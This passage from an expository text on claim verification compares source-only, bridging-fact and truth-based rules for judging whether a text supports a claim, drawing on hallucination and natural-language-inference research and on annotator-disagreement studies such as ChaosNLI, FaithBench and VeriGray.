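Moving a claim into the present is less safe. A 2009 article that calls Berlusconi prime minister supports "Berlusconi was prime minister in 2009" but not "Berlusconi is prime minister" in a summary written today. The second claim assumes that he stayed in office. How long such an assumption remains reasonable depends on the kind of fact, since recorded birthplaces rarely change but jobs often do. If a summary of an old source uses the present tense, a checker should either require a date or treat the assumption that nothing has changed as a bridging fact that needs its own support.

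### Background that the source denies

A source can also contradict part of what its readers believe. If a novel places Paris in Italy, a chapter about Algerians in Paris no longer supports the claim that there are Algerians in France. It is then hard to decide how much other background knowledge to keep. The Seine presumably still runs through the novel's Paris, but it may be unclear whether people there speak French.

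David Lewis considered this problem in *Truth in Fiction* (1978). On his first proposal, roughly, we keep the real world as it is except where the story requires a change. On his second, we start from what people in the community where the story originated generally believed about the world. He illustrates the difference with a story in which Sherlock Holmes concludes that a snake killed its victim after climbing down a bell rope. The zoologist Carl Gans had argued that the snake, which he took to be a Russell's viper, couldn't climb a rope. Holmes got the case wrong if we add this fact to the story, but he solved it if we add only what Victorian readers commonly believed.

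Old nonfiction raises the same question. Suppose an encyclopedia from 1995 states that spacecraft have visited every planet except one, and the claim is that no spacecraft had visited Pluto by then. Readers in 1995 counted nine planets, and anyone who knew that spacecraft had visited the other eight could infer the claim. Astronomers stopped classing Pluto as a planet in 2006, so a reader who counts only those eight would think the encyclopedia's sentence is false and would not connect it to Pluto. A checker that uses only current background knowledge would therefore reject a claim that is true and that the encyclopedia supports.

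## Supported by the source, or merely true

The claim about Pluto is both true and supported by the encyclopedia, but a claim can be one without the other. Researchers call a generated text faithful if it agrees with the source the program received, and factual if it agrees with the facts, whatever the source contains. Faithfulness is also called "factual consistency", an unfortunate name because a text can be factually consistent in this sense and still be false.

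*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries that are hard to judge, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats the passage is faithful but not factual. Papers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, so if a developer reports that a model hallucinates in 5 percent of its answers, readers can't tell whether the model departed from its sources or from the facts.

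Faithfulness is thus textual entailment, while factuality doesn't depend on the source. The two are still connected, because whatever follows strictly from a true source is true. Textual entailment gives a weaker guarantee, since likely inferences sometimes fail and the background beliefs used to connect the source to the claim can be wrong. For example, a reader who wrongly believes that Exit Glacier is in the Arctic might infer from a true report of a crowd at the glacier that there was a crowd in the Arctic.

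### Misusing the source and adding to it

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful text. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that readers can't infer from the source. One example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and was likely to face Sadiq Khan. A program's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic, because both Khan and the office of mayor are in the article but the program connected them wrongly. The journalist's own summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic, because the article doesn't give the year.

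Later papers often describe the distinction as contradicting the source versus going beyond it. This is simpler but not quite the same, since nothing in the article rules out that Khan had once been mayor. Maynez and colleagues are also very strict about background facts that connect things mentioned in the source. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, they count a reference to "President Obama" in a journalist's summary as an intrinsic hallucination.

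Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 articles with one-sentence summaries from four programs and from the BBC's journalists. The programs were far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The best program's summaries were faithful to the article 26.9 percent of the time. Another 7.8 percent were unfaithful, but all three annotators, who could consult Wikipedia and Google, judged them true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the article, were wrong. This is a little harsh, because a summary on which the annotators disagreed didn't count as true.

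The journalists' summaries were no more faithful, and 76.9 percent of them contained a hallucination. This is because each "summary" was the article's opening sentence, which the researchers had separated from the rest. A journalist who gives the year in the opening sentence doesn't need to repeat it later. Maynez and colleagues assumed these sentences were true and didn't check them. They favored letting summaries draw on background knowledge, provided the result is factual.

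### "According to this source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a test to define a related notion, attribution. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the program supplies a passage with it and "a generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to this passage, ...", completed with the statement. Here too, the statement has to make sense on its own. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The test also fixes a time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true only from a certain date.

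A speaker who says "according to" doesn't vouch for the statement, so "According to the passage, water has a smell" is correct if the passage says so, even though water has none. Rashkin and colleagues accordingly tell annotators to ignore whether the source is trustworthy. The source must still contribute something, so "According to the report on the submarine, Moscow is the capital of Russia" is wrong, although Moscow is the capital. "According to the guidebook, Moscow is the capital of Russia" is fine if the guidebook says so, however well known the fact is. The "according to" test therefore does what the background-alone condition was meant to do, without rejecting sources that state familiar facts.

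Judging whether a source supports a claim still requires background knowledge. Harrison was born on February 25, 1943, and the album came out in November 1968, so the hearer has to subtract to get his age at the time. Rashkin and colleagues also give a harder case, in which the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues note that such knowledge "may vary from person to person". The hearer also has to assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions, which the source specifies only for the first film.

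Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly, without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys. But the researchers concede that raters "inevitably draw inferences using individual world knowledge" once statements and evidence become complex. The generic hearer is therefore another version of the typical reader, and it is just as uncertain what this person knows.

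One piece of their guidance, borrowed from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, does narrow it down. They ask annotators to imagine they wrote the source and consider whether they would accept the statement as an accurate representation of it. This favors what a writer conveyed over what a clever reader can work out, much as common ground does.

### Five claims about a minister

Suppose the source is a single sentence: "The minister left Nairobi on Monday morning and landed in Paris that evening." Suppose also that the context shows the minister is a woman. We can judge claims about her by three rules. Under "source only", a checker may add only its knowledge of English to the sentence. Under "bridging facts", it may also use ordinary facts that link the sentence to the claim, but not facts that establish the claim by themselves. Under "truth", it accepts any true statement.

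| Claim | Source only | Bridging facts | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was in Paris on Monday. | supported | supported | accepted if the report is right |
| She was in France on Monday. | not supported | supported | accepted if the report is right |
| Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. | not supported | not supported | accepted |
| She is Kenyan. | not supported | not supported | depends on who she is |
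| She spent Monday in Asia. | not supported | contradicted | rejected if the report is right |

A reader needs only English to infer the claim about Paris, because "that evening" means Monday evening. The city's main airport, Charles de Gaulle, is outside the city limits, but hardly anyone understands "landed in Paris" so narrowly. The claim about France, like the one about the Algerians, requires background knowledge, in this case that Paris is in France.

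Background knowledge alone is enough to establish Nairobi's status. The reporter would have to say that the article didn't contain this information, but it is easy to accept the claim as supported because the article mentions Nairobi and the claim is obviously true.

"She is Kenyan" doesn't follow from the sentence, though it is more tempting because most ministers who fly out of Nairobi may well be Kenyan. She could also be a French minister flying home from a visit, which would need no special explanation. Under the truth rule, the checker has to look beyond the sentence to find out who she is.

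The claim about Asia shows that bridging facts can also count against a claim. The minister was in Nairobi in the morning and Paris in the evening, so a checker can rule the claim out only by using the facts that Nairobi is in Africa and Paris is in Europe. She may have changed planes in Doha, which is in Asia, but she didn't spend the day there. A source-only check with two labels, "supported" and "not supported", would give this false claim the same label as the true one about France.

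The truth rule can be stricter than the other two. If the newspaper got the day wrong and the minister flew on Tuesday, the claim that she was in Paris on Monday fails under the truth rule but passes under the others. Some researchers combine rules. Maynez and colleagues, for instance, report a score that includes every summary that is faithful or factual, so a summary can pass by repeating the source's mistakes or by correcting them.

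### The case for the source alone

Anyone with the source can repeat a source-only check without sharing the checker's knowledge or trusting its memory. This matters most when mistakes can do serious harm and readers are in a hurry. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for clinical answers. Doctors often don't have time to search a long guideline for the passage behind a citation, so the paper proposes that a program put a word-for-word quote next to every claim. The reader can then check the answer without opening another document.

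To see how well this works, they gave 14 models relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions that another model had written from the same guidelines. Software checked whether the quotes were in the cited sections. An LLM judge then received the question, a claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported every point of the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, it agreed well with two of the researchers (Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 and 0.81).

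Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent of the claims. For the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the quotes fully supported 78.3 percent. Most failures were claims that added something small to what the quote said. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quote gives the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A doctor glancing at it could easily assume it also covers the timing.

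However, the result depends heavily on what counts as the source. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections the models had read, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. So the model had mostly read the evidence but not quoted it, which is inconvenient for the reader but much less worrying than invention.

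The source-only rule can also require support that the intended readers don't need. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote that high-intensity statins are preferred for certain patients because they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50 percent, and it listed the doses. The quote includes the phrase "high-intensity LDL-C reductions" but not the percentage or the doses, so the judge found only partial support. A cardiologist would know that American guidelines define high-intensity statin treatment as treatment that lowers LDL cholesterol by at least 50 percent, so the percentage is a bridging fact for that reader. A patient reading the same answer would need a quote that gives the definition.

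A claim can pass the check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a guideline may be out of date, and that a claim can be clinically correct even when its quote doesn't fully support it.

### The case for ordinary reading

A reporter who writes that the minister landed in Paris expects every reader to understand that the minister landed in France, and an editor would cut the explanation that Paris is in France. A checker that rejects the claim about France is rejecting something the reporter meant readers to understand. It will also raise many alarms about sentences that nobody disputes, such as the summary that mentions "President Obama", and reviewers may stop taking its alarms seriously.

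The trouble with the bridging-facts rule is that checkers can disagree about what K contains. If a checker's K includes the generalization that ministers who fly out of Nairobi are usually Kenyan, the checker will accept the claim about her nationality as very likely, while still arguably following the rule.

Recording assumptions would have helped with the pairs about mad cows and Nirvana, and it helps here too. A reviewer can check "Supported, given that Paris is in France" in a second, while "Supported, given that ministers who fly out of Nairobi are usually Kenyan" immediately looks suspicious. With such a record, the rule keeps most of the appeal of source-only checking, because another person can still repeat the check, and it agrees much better with how people read. It seems the better default for most news and reference texts. Where a wrong assumption could hurt someone, as with drug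 doses, insisting on a quote is probably worthwhile.

### The case for truth

Many people who ask for a summary want to understand a subject and don't much care which document each fact came from. Maynez and colleagues mention sports reports, which are better if the writer understands the game, and summaries for a particular audience, which must account for what that audience knows. FaithBench has a label, "benign", for additions that readers accept or welcome because general knowledge supports them.

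Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) criticize source-only checking in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They argue that people usually add outside material to a summary to explain something, while language models more often make it up. A source-only check treats both as hallucination, which puts human writers at a disadvantage.

They tested this on summaries from five collections, comparing human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and checked them, first against the source plus web pages and then against the source alone. The change mattered only in SciNews, which pairs research papers with accounts for the general public. With the source alone, the human accounts scored 0.689, which was 0.052 below the models' average. With web pages included, the human accounts scored about the same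 as the human summaries in the other collections.

This is good evidence that source-only checking is unfair to popular science writing. A journalist does the job well by explaining what a protein does, even if the original paper doesn't because its readers already know. But the evidence doesn't extend much further. In the other four collections, which cover Chinese fiction, news, academic talks and European law, the human summaries beat the average model by 0.063 to 0.065 even when checked against the source alone. Liu and colleagues also inferred the writers' intentions from the kind of text and the recovery in the scores, without asking the writers or sorting the additions by purpose.

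Even if the truth rule is a good test of usefulness, it can't be a test of support, because its result doesn't depend on the source. We could replace the sentence about the minister with a recipe, and "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" would still pass. If a program cites the sentence about the minister for this claim, a reader who checks the citation won't find support for it. The reader also can't tell the program's reliable additions from its mistakes, since neither has a source.

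A true statement that the source doesn't support may still belong in a summary. Rashkin and colleagues describe a summary of a football article in which the English club Blackpool "are bottom of the championship and look set to be relegated". The article reports that Blackpool expect to play in League One the following season. A reader who knows that League One is the division below can infer the relegation but not the club's exact position in the table. The writer probably assumed that followers of the sport knew the position, and they may have welcomed the reminder. Annotators correctly rejected the summary as unattributable, but with a second label such as "true, not from this source", an editor would have known that the sentence could stay, perhaps with another citation.

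### When a test applies the wrong criterion

Confusing support with truth can distort the tests researchers use to compare programs. In many of these tests, a model answers general-knowledge questions, and a checker labels each answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that this comparison may measure faithfulness to the reference when researchers want to measure factual correctness.

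Let R be the reference and c a claim in the model's answer. In the notation used above, an answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it contains at least one claim c such that

R ⊬ c,

and it fails the correctness criterion if it contains at least one claim c such that

R ⊢ not-c, or c is a specific factual claim and is false.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" passes both criteria and "Lyon" fails both. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because the date is wrong. The criteria give different results only when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues give "Paris, the capital of France" as an example, but the question already supplies the extra words. "Paris, on the Seine" would be a clearer example, because it is correct but the one-word reference doesn't entail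 it.

One test of how often this matters used 300 questions from three standard collections, each answered by three small models. An annotator checked the 900 answers, using web searches where the reference wasn't enough, and judged 499 correct. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3 percent (kappa 0.808).

Seven LLM judges then labeled the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or fails to support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. Another counted only contradictions and false details, and specified that absence from the reference is not contradiction. The table totals the results for three of the judges over all 900 answers. A false alarm is an answer the judge flagged but the annotator accepted, and a miss is the reverse.

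| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms | Faithfulness prompt: misses | Correctness prompt: false alarms | Correctness prompt: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the acceptable answers. An entailment classifier, given the reference as the text and the answer as the claim, did worse, flagging 468 of the 499.

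Two further experiments suggest the criterion is responsible. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers, the share of acceptable answers that a faithfulness prompt flagged fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent. They also tested a longer, more structured faithfulness prompt and a terse correctness prompt on GPT-5 Mini, and found that changing the criterion made a detectable difference but changing the structure did not.

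The false alarms are errors only if correctness is the goal, as Valjakka and colleagues stress. GPT-5.4 arguably did what the faithfulness prompt asked. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, seems to have accepted many claims that were true but not supported by the source. This brought its judgments closer to the annotator's, but may mean it followed the prompt less closely. No one labeled the answers for faithfulness, so we can't tell from the study which judge followed the instructions better.

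The results are also compatible with using faithfulness as a standard for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. A user who asks a program to summarize a document expects the summary to stay within it. Someone who writes "Paris" in an answer key, however, isn't trying to list everything true about the city, so it makes little sense to penalize an answer for saying more. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which criterion they want, state it in the judge's prompt, and check a sample of the labels against those of people who apply the same criterion.

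### One definition for both

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) think a single definition could cover both criteria. They start with a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

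On their account, the two researchers agree about what hallucination is and differ about what to compare the answer with. An evaluator has to specify three things:

- the reference world, which determines what counts as true and may be a document, a database or the real world
- the view, meaning the part of that world that the model can see
- the conflict policy, which settles what takes priority when sources of information disagree.

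Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In the Holmes example, the summarization researcher uses the passage as the reference world, while the other researcher uses the real world.

This discipline is useful and would have prevented the confusion that Valjakka and colleagues found. It also makes the contrast between faithfulness and factuality look less absolute. Liu and colleagues admit that nobody can write down every fact about the world, so an evaluator has to use something like a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. In practice, a test of factuality is often a test of faithfulness to a larger source that the evaluator trusts.

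The definition works less well for claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the sentence about the minister is the whole reference world, "She is Kenyan" is unknown and therefore not a hallucination, although Maynez and colleagues would have called it an extrinsic one. An evaluator can avoid this by declaring the source complete, so that whatever it leaves out is false. Liu and colleagues do something like this in an example about a company's earnings, where they treat the article as a "complete and authoritative description of the events". But this assumption, which LoBue and Yates called omniscience, is rarely true of a news report. The minister surely has some nationality even if the report omits it, so not every claim about her nationality can be false.

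A claim is supported only if it comes out true when checked against the source, so "unknown" counts as a failure along with "false". This test doesn't require pretending that the source is complete, and it is stricter than the absence of hallucination in the unified sense. A summary could add that the minister flew first class, slept badly and met her brother at the airport. With the one-sentence report as the reference world, these details would be unknown, so they would be unsupported without being hallucinations.

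## How human annotators decide what they may assume

Annotators find it harder to reject a claim they know to be true than one they know nothing about, such as how the minister slept. In a pair from the third RTE contest, which Poliak reprints, the text describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the claim is that he is a Wimbledon champion. Becker won Wimbledon three times, and most people who recognize his name know him for it, but the organizers labeled the claim "not entailed".

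An annotator may use knowledge of tennis to connect the text with the claim (the joint condition) but must not accept the claim just because Becker's victories are famous (the background-alone condition). To follow both conditions, the annotator has to imagine a reader who knows what Wimbledon is but not how Becker did there.

### Imagining a reader who doesn't know

People are bad at this kind of imagining. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave students short arguments and asked whether the conclusions followed logically from the premises. The students accepted 71 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 percent of those with unbelievable ones. Their beliefs influenced their answers even though they knew their task was to judge the logic. An annotator judging the Becker pair is in much the same position.

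Annotators can also easily use background knowledge without noticing. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) is about sentences that leave an activity unstated. For example, "Ann began the book" doesn't specify whether she began reading or writing it. Crowdworkers often disagreed about what followed from such sentences, which the paper attributes to "the difficulty in imagining a different scenario". A worker who thinks only of reading will treat it as part of the text. The paper suggests that workers would reach a consensus if they could discuss the scenarios they had imagined.

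Changing a name can help an annotator check whether the text supports a claim. If the text about Becker were about an invented player called Karl Huber, nobody would conclude that Huber had won Wimbledon, so the original text can't be what supports that claim about Becker. The change removes the annotator's knowledge of Becker without removing their knowledge of tennis. But it can also remove facts that a good inference needs. If we rename Paris in the pair about the Algerians, we lose the bridging fact that Paris is in France, and the inference fails. The annotator still has to choose which facts about the named person or place to keep, as in belief contraction.

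The guidelines for the second and third contests, which Poliak also reprints, give examples of what annotators could assume. A company has a chief executive, who is an employee and therefore a person. The president of a country is one of its citizens, and a country's capital is in that country. These are general facts that hold whichever company or country is named. The annotators of 2005 had already gone further by accepting the expansion of BSE, though they did not accept the full title of the Nirvana song.

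### How often the RTE annotators agreed

For the 2005 contest, the person who created a pair labeled it first. A second judge then labeled it without seeing the documents it came from. The two agreed on roughly 80 percent of the pairs, according to PASCAL. Some of that agreement is luck, because about half of the pairs were entailments, and two people who guessed would agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this as follows:

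κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

PASCAL calls this moderate agreement. After the organizers discarded the disputed and controversial pairs, 1,367 of roughly 2,000 remained. Three other research groups later judged some or all of the pairs in the development or test data and agreed with the official labels on 91 to 96 percent of those they judged.

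These later figures are much higher only because the organizers had removed the disputed pairs. If new judges match the official label on 95 percent of the remaining pairs, and would have matched any label on only half of the removed pairs, they would have matched on about 80 percent of the original set, no better than the first two judges.

Three assessors labeled all the data in the 2011 contest, and their agreement was nearly perfect. Bentivogli and colleagues report a kappa above 0.98, but they calculated it after a reconciliation phase meant to remove the assessors' mistakes and "leave only real disagreements". An assessor who changed a label at this stage may have corrected a slip or adopted a colleague's assumptions, and the final kappa is the same either way. Most of the sentences were also easy to reject, since only about 6 percent of the judgments in the test data were entailments.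 Where at least one assessor had accepted the pair, agreement was still about 95 percent.

Discarding disputed pairs makes sense for a contest, because it would be unfair to mark a program wrong for giving the same answer as one of two competent judges. PASCAL aimed for "non-controversial judgments". But the definition of entailment refers to a typical reader, and the disputed pairs are the ones that could show how much readers vary. If people disagree about a pair because only some of them know a fact that links the source to the claim, the pair is likely to be discarded. The remaining pairs mostly need either no outside knowledge or knowledge that nearly everyone has. A program that does well on them may still use far too much background knowledge, or too little, on other pairs.

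Similarly, in a pilot run for FaithBench, the collection of hard summaries, Bao and colleagues found that many sports summaries required knowledge of European sports terms that their annotators didn't have. They then inspected all the passages and removed the problematic samples. This made the labels more reliable, but it also excluded cases in which a fan and a newcomer would have disagreed.

### What SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER tell their annotators

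Later collections are much larger, and their instructions differ on outside knowledge. For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three claims. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) summarizes the task as writing one claim that is "definitely true given the caption", one that "may be true" and one that is "definitely false". The original prompt, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, told workers to use only the caption and "what you know about the world". Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Bowman kept that phrase for MultiNLI (2018), which replaces the captions with fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and other kinds of text.

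This phrase permits the joint condition but omits the background-alone condition. The omission hardly matters for captions, since nobody knows in advance whether an unnamed woman in a photo is outdoors. It matters more for MultiNLI, because its texts often mention real people and places that the workers may already know a good deal about.

FEVER (2018), a fact-checking dataset by James Thorne and colleagues, had the opposite problem. Its claims are about people, films and places with Wikipedia articles, so annotators often knew whether a claim was true before looking for evidence. They had to select sentences from Wikipedia and judge whether "only the selected sentences" gave them strong reason to believe that the claim was true or that it was false. If they needed another fact, they could add a sentence from a linked article. This moves the bridging fact from background knowledge (K) to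 the source text (T), just as citing an atlas would for the location of Tauranga.

Of the three rules, FEVER's comes closest to the two conditions, because it requires annotators to set aside what they already believe about the claim. But it doesn't specify how much background knowledge they may use to interpret the selected sentences, and "strong reason" allows inferences that are only likely. Careful annotators could disagree under any of the three rules.

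### Fifty or a hundred opinions

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether such disagreements are just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five collections, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They kept the instructions light and asked for the raters' "best judgment" because they wanted to see what people infer when nobody tells them which knowledge to use. After they removed unreliable raters and unclear pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

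If disagreement is noise around one right answer, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve, with two humps appearing only if people understand the pair in two different ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted both a single curve and a combination of several curves to the rest. For most pairs, the two predicted the ten ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the combination almost always did better, so the raters of those pairs fell into groups that also appeared in the ratings set aside.

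In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe ChaosNLI, a dataset for which they collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five labels had agreed. With the new labels, the majority label changed for about 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. Because these were the most disputed pairs, the changes affect only 4 to 5 percent of the full development sets.

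In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labels were "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neutral". One of the original labels came from the worker who wrote the claim and had presumably pictured the music while writing it. In another pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral".

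Carelessness doesn't explain these splits very well. Nie and colleagues required every worker to pass a test of five easy pairs, which about 40 percent failed, and then kept checking them with hidden test questions. They also had a separate panel label random samples of 200 pairs, with 100 labels per pair. Its majority label matched the first panel's for 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MultiNLI pairs, and the two panels' label proportions were also close. A split vote on a pair is therefore fairly stable, though it doesn't show what the annotators disagreed about.

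### Why annotators differ

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and 60 others, and sorted possible sources of annotator disagreement into ten categories. The largest category was inferences that are only probable, which by themselves accounted for about 29 percent of the pairs. In one of these pairs, someone remarks "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 accepted the claim that Sir James thinks it's absurd, and 35 chose "neutral". Presumably they all knew that a nod usually means agreement, but they differed about whether that was enough to accept the claim.

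Other disputes are about the meanings of words, such as whether a stadium that holds 40,000 people holds "many". Some arise because the guidelines don't specify details such as the time at which a claim has to be true. Jiang and de Marneffe also found that annotators sometimes accepted claims that added small details to the text, depending on how prominent the details were. One text gives the share of empty beds at a hospital company, and 97 of 100 annotators accepted a claim that added "said the report", although the text mentions no report. When a claim added "American" to a text about "current history", 32 accepted it. Only seven accepted a claim about hiring windsurfing equipment that added "all year round".

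Jiang and de Marneffe point out that this is a problem for people who evaluate generated text, because a summary containing an invented report is inaccurate. It also adds to the earlier worry about relative clauses and titles, because a well-known fact in a minor position is both familiar and easy to overlook.

None of the ten categories is specifically for differences in background knowledge, although some may include such differences. In one MultiNLI text, Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, builds something for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The claim is that Jahangir served as Mughal prime minister. Of the 100 annotators, 24 chose "entailment", 45 chose "neutral" and 31 chose "contradiction". Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the split to uncertainty about whether the text and the claim refer to the same prime minister. But annotators who knew that Jahangir was the Mughal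 emperor had another reason to reject the claim.

The more recent *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines LiveNLI and VariErr, two collections of MultiNLI pairs in which annotators explained their labels in writing. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight categories. Six rely on the text, and the other two, factual and inferential knowledge, rely on knowledge of the world. A second annotator sorted 100 explanations from each collection, and agreement between the two annotators had kappas of 0.83 and 0.79.

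Hong and colleagues then compared four annotators in each collection who had labeled the same pairs. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54 percent of explanations and another in only 16 percent. In VariErr, the range was 12 to 30 percent. Since the pairs were the same, the differences must come from the annotators. One VariErr annotator rarely relied on world knowledge and justified 44 percent of labels by pointing out that the text didn't mention something. This person seems to have asked what the text states, while others asked what they would conclude from it. Both approaches are reasonable because the instructions don't specify which to use.

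Annotators who chose the same label often had different reasons, so they may still have disagreed about what the reader may assume. Hong and colleagues measured how much the four annotators' categories overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In LiveNLI, the overlap was 0.62 when all four chose the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. In VariErr, where the annotators agreed more often, the two figures were further apart, at 0.76 and 0.56.

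These studies don't establish how often background knowledge causes disagreement, because an explanation shows what one annotator relied on but not what another lacked. In their explanations, annotators seldom mentioned specific facts and more often relied on general expectations about how people and things behave. The texts may be the reason, since understanding a few lines of fiction or a telephone conversation rarely requires a fact that only some readers know.

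### Labels between "supported" and "unsupported"

Summaries of news and reference articles depend more on specific facts, and some researchers have added labels for them. FaithBench has 660 summaries, selected mainly because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Most of its 11 annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations, and their instructions included "Do not confuse 'faithful' with 'factual'". Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could use "benign" for acceptable additions and "questionable" for parts of a summary that people were likely to disagree about. For example, writing "Joe Biden" where the source has "President Biden" is benign, while changing a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is questionable.

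The extra labels cover borderline cases, but the annotators didn't apply them consistently. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. It was 0.748 for the two clear labels. When they counted benign additions as consistent, it fell to 0.679, and when they also included "questionable" as a third class, it fell to 0.58. In the first round, before the annotators discussed their labels, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. The "questionable" label is especially hard to agree on, because each annotator has to predict whether other people would disagree about the case.

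Two of FaithBench's own examples are also hard to reconcile, as the BSE and "Teen Spirit" examples were almost twenty years earlier. One source names the directors and writers of *Finding Dory* without mentioning that it is a film, and the annotators labeled the addition of "film" benign. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases by February 22, 2020, in China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases "of the disease", and the annotators labeled this an unwanted extrinsic hallucination because the source doesn't mention a disease. But FaithBench reserves that label for additions that aren't factual, and nearly every reader knows which disease it was.

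RAGTruth, a collection published by Cheng Niu and colleagues in 2024, separates truth from support more simply. Its annotators marked the words in a model's answer that the source didn't support, and could flag a marked passage as an "implicit truth" if it was probably true anyway. Flagged passages still count as hallucinations, but researchers who want to excuse them can use the flag to find them.

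Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, list RAGTruth among the collections that ignore ambiguity about outside knowledge, which seems a little harsh given this flag. Their own collection, VeriGray, goes further and has a separate label, "out-dependent", for sentences that need outside knowledge. If D is the document and E is knowledge of the world, not counting knowledge of the language, a sentence s is out-dependent when

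D ⊬ s and D, E ⊢ s.

In the main example from Ding and colleagues, a news article reports that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest man to put on a green jacket, and that he got his sixth in 1986. A summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they would call the summary supported, while other readers might not see the connection. Ding and colleagues use this case to criticize the "generic hearer" of Rashkin and colleagues, since real annotators differ in culture and expertise. A fan and a newcomer can both give the same answer with the new label, because neither has to decide what a typical reader knows.

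Two graduate students labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They searched the web when the source document wasn't enough, and had to cite a reliable page for every sentence they labeled "out-dependent", meaning that its support came from outside knowledge. About 74 percent of the sentences followed from the document, 15 percent were unfaithful and 9 percent were out-dependent. The share of unsupported sentences is therefore 15 percent if outside knowledge is allowed and 24 percent if it isn't. This is probably the clearest measure so far of how much the choice of rule can matter, although it comes from only one kind of task.

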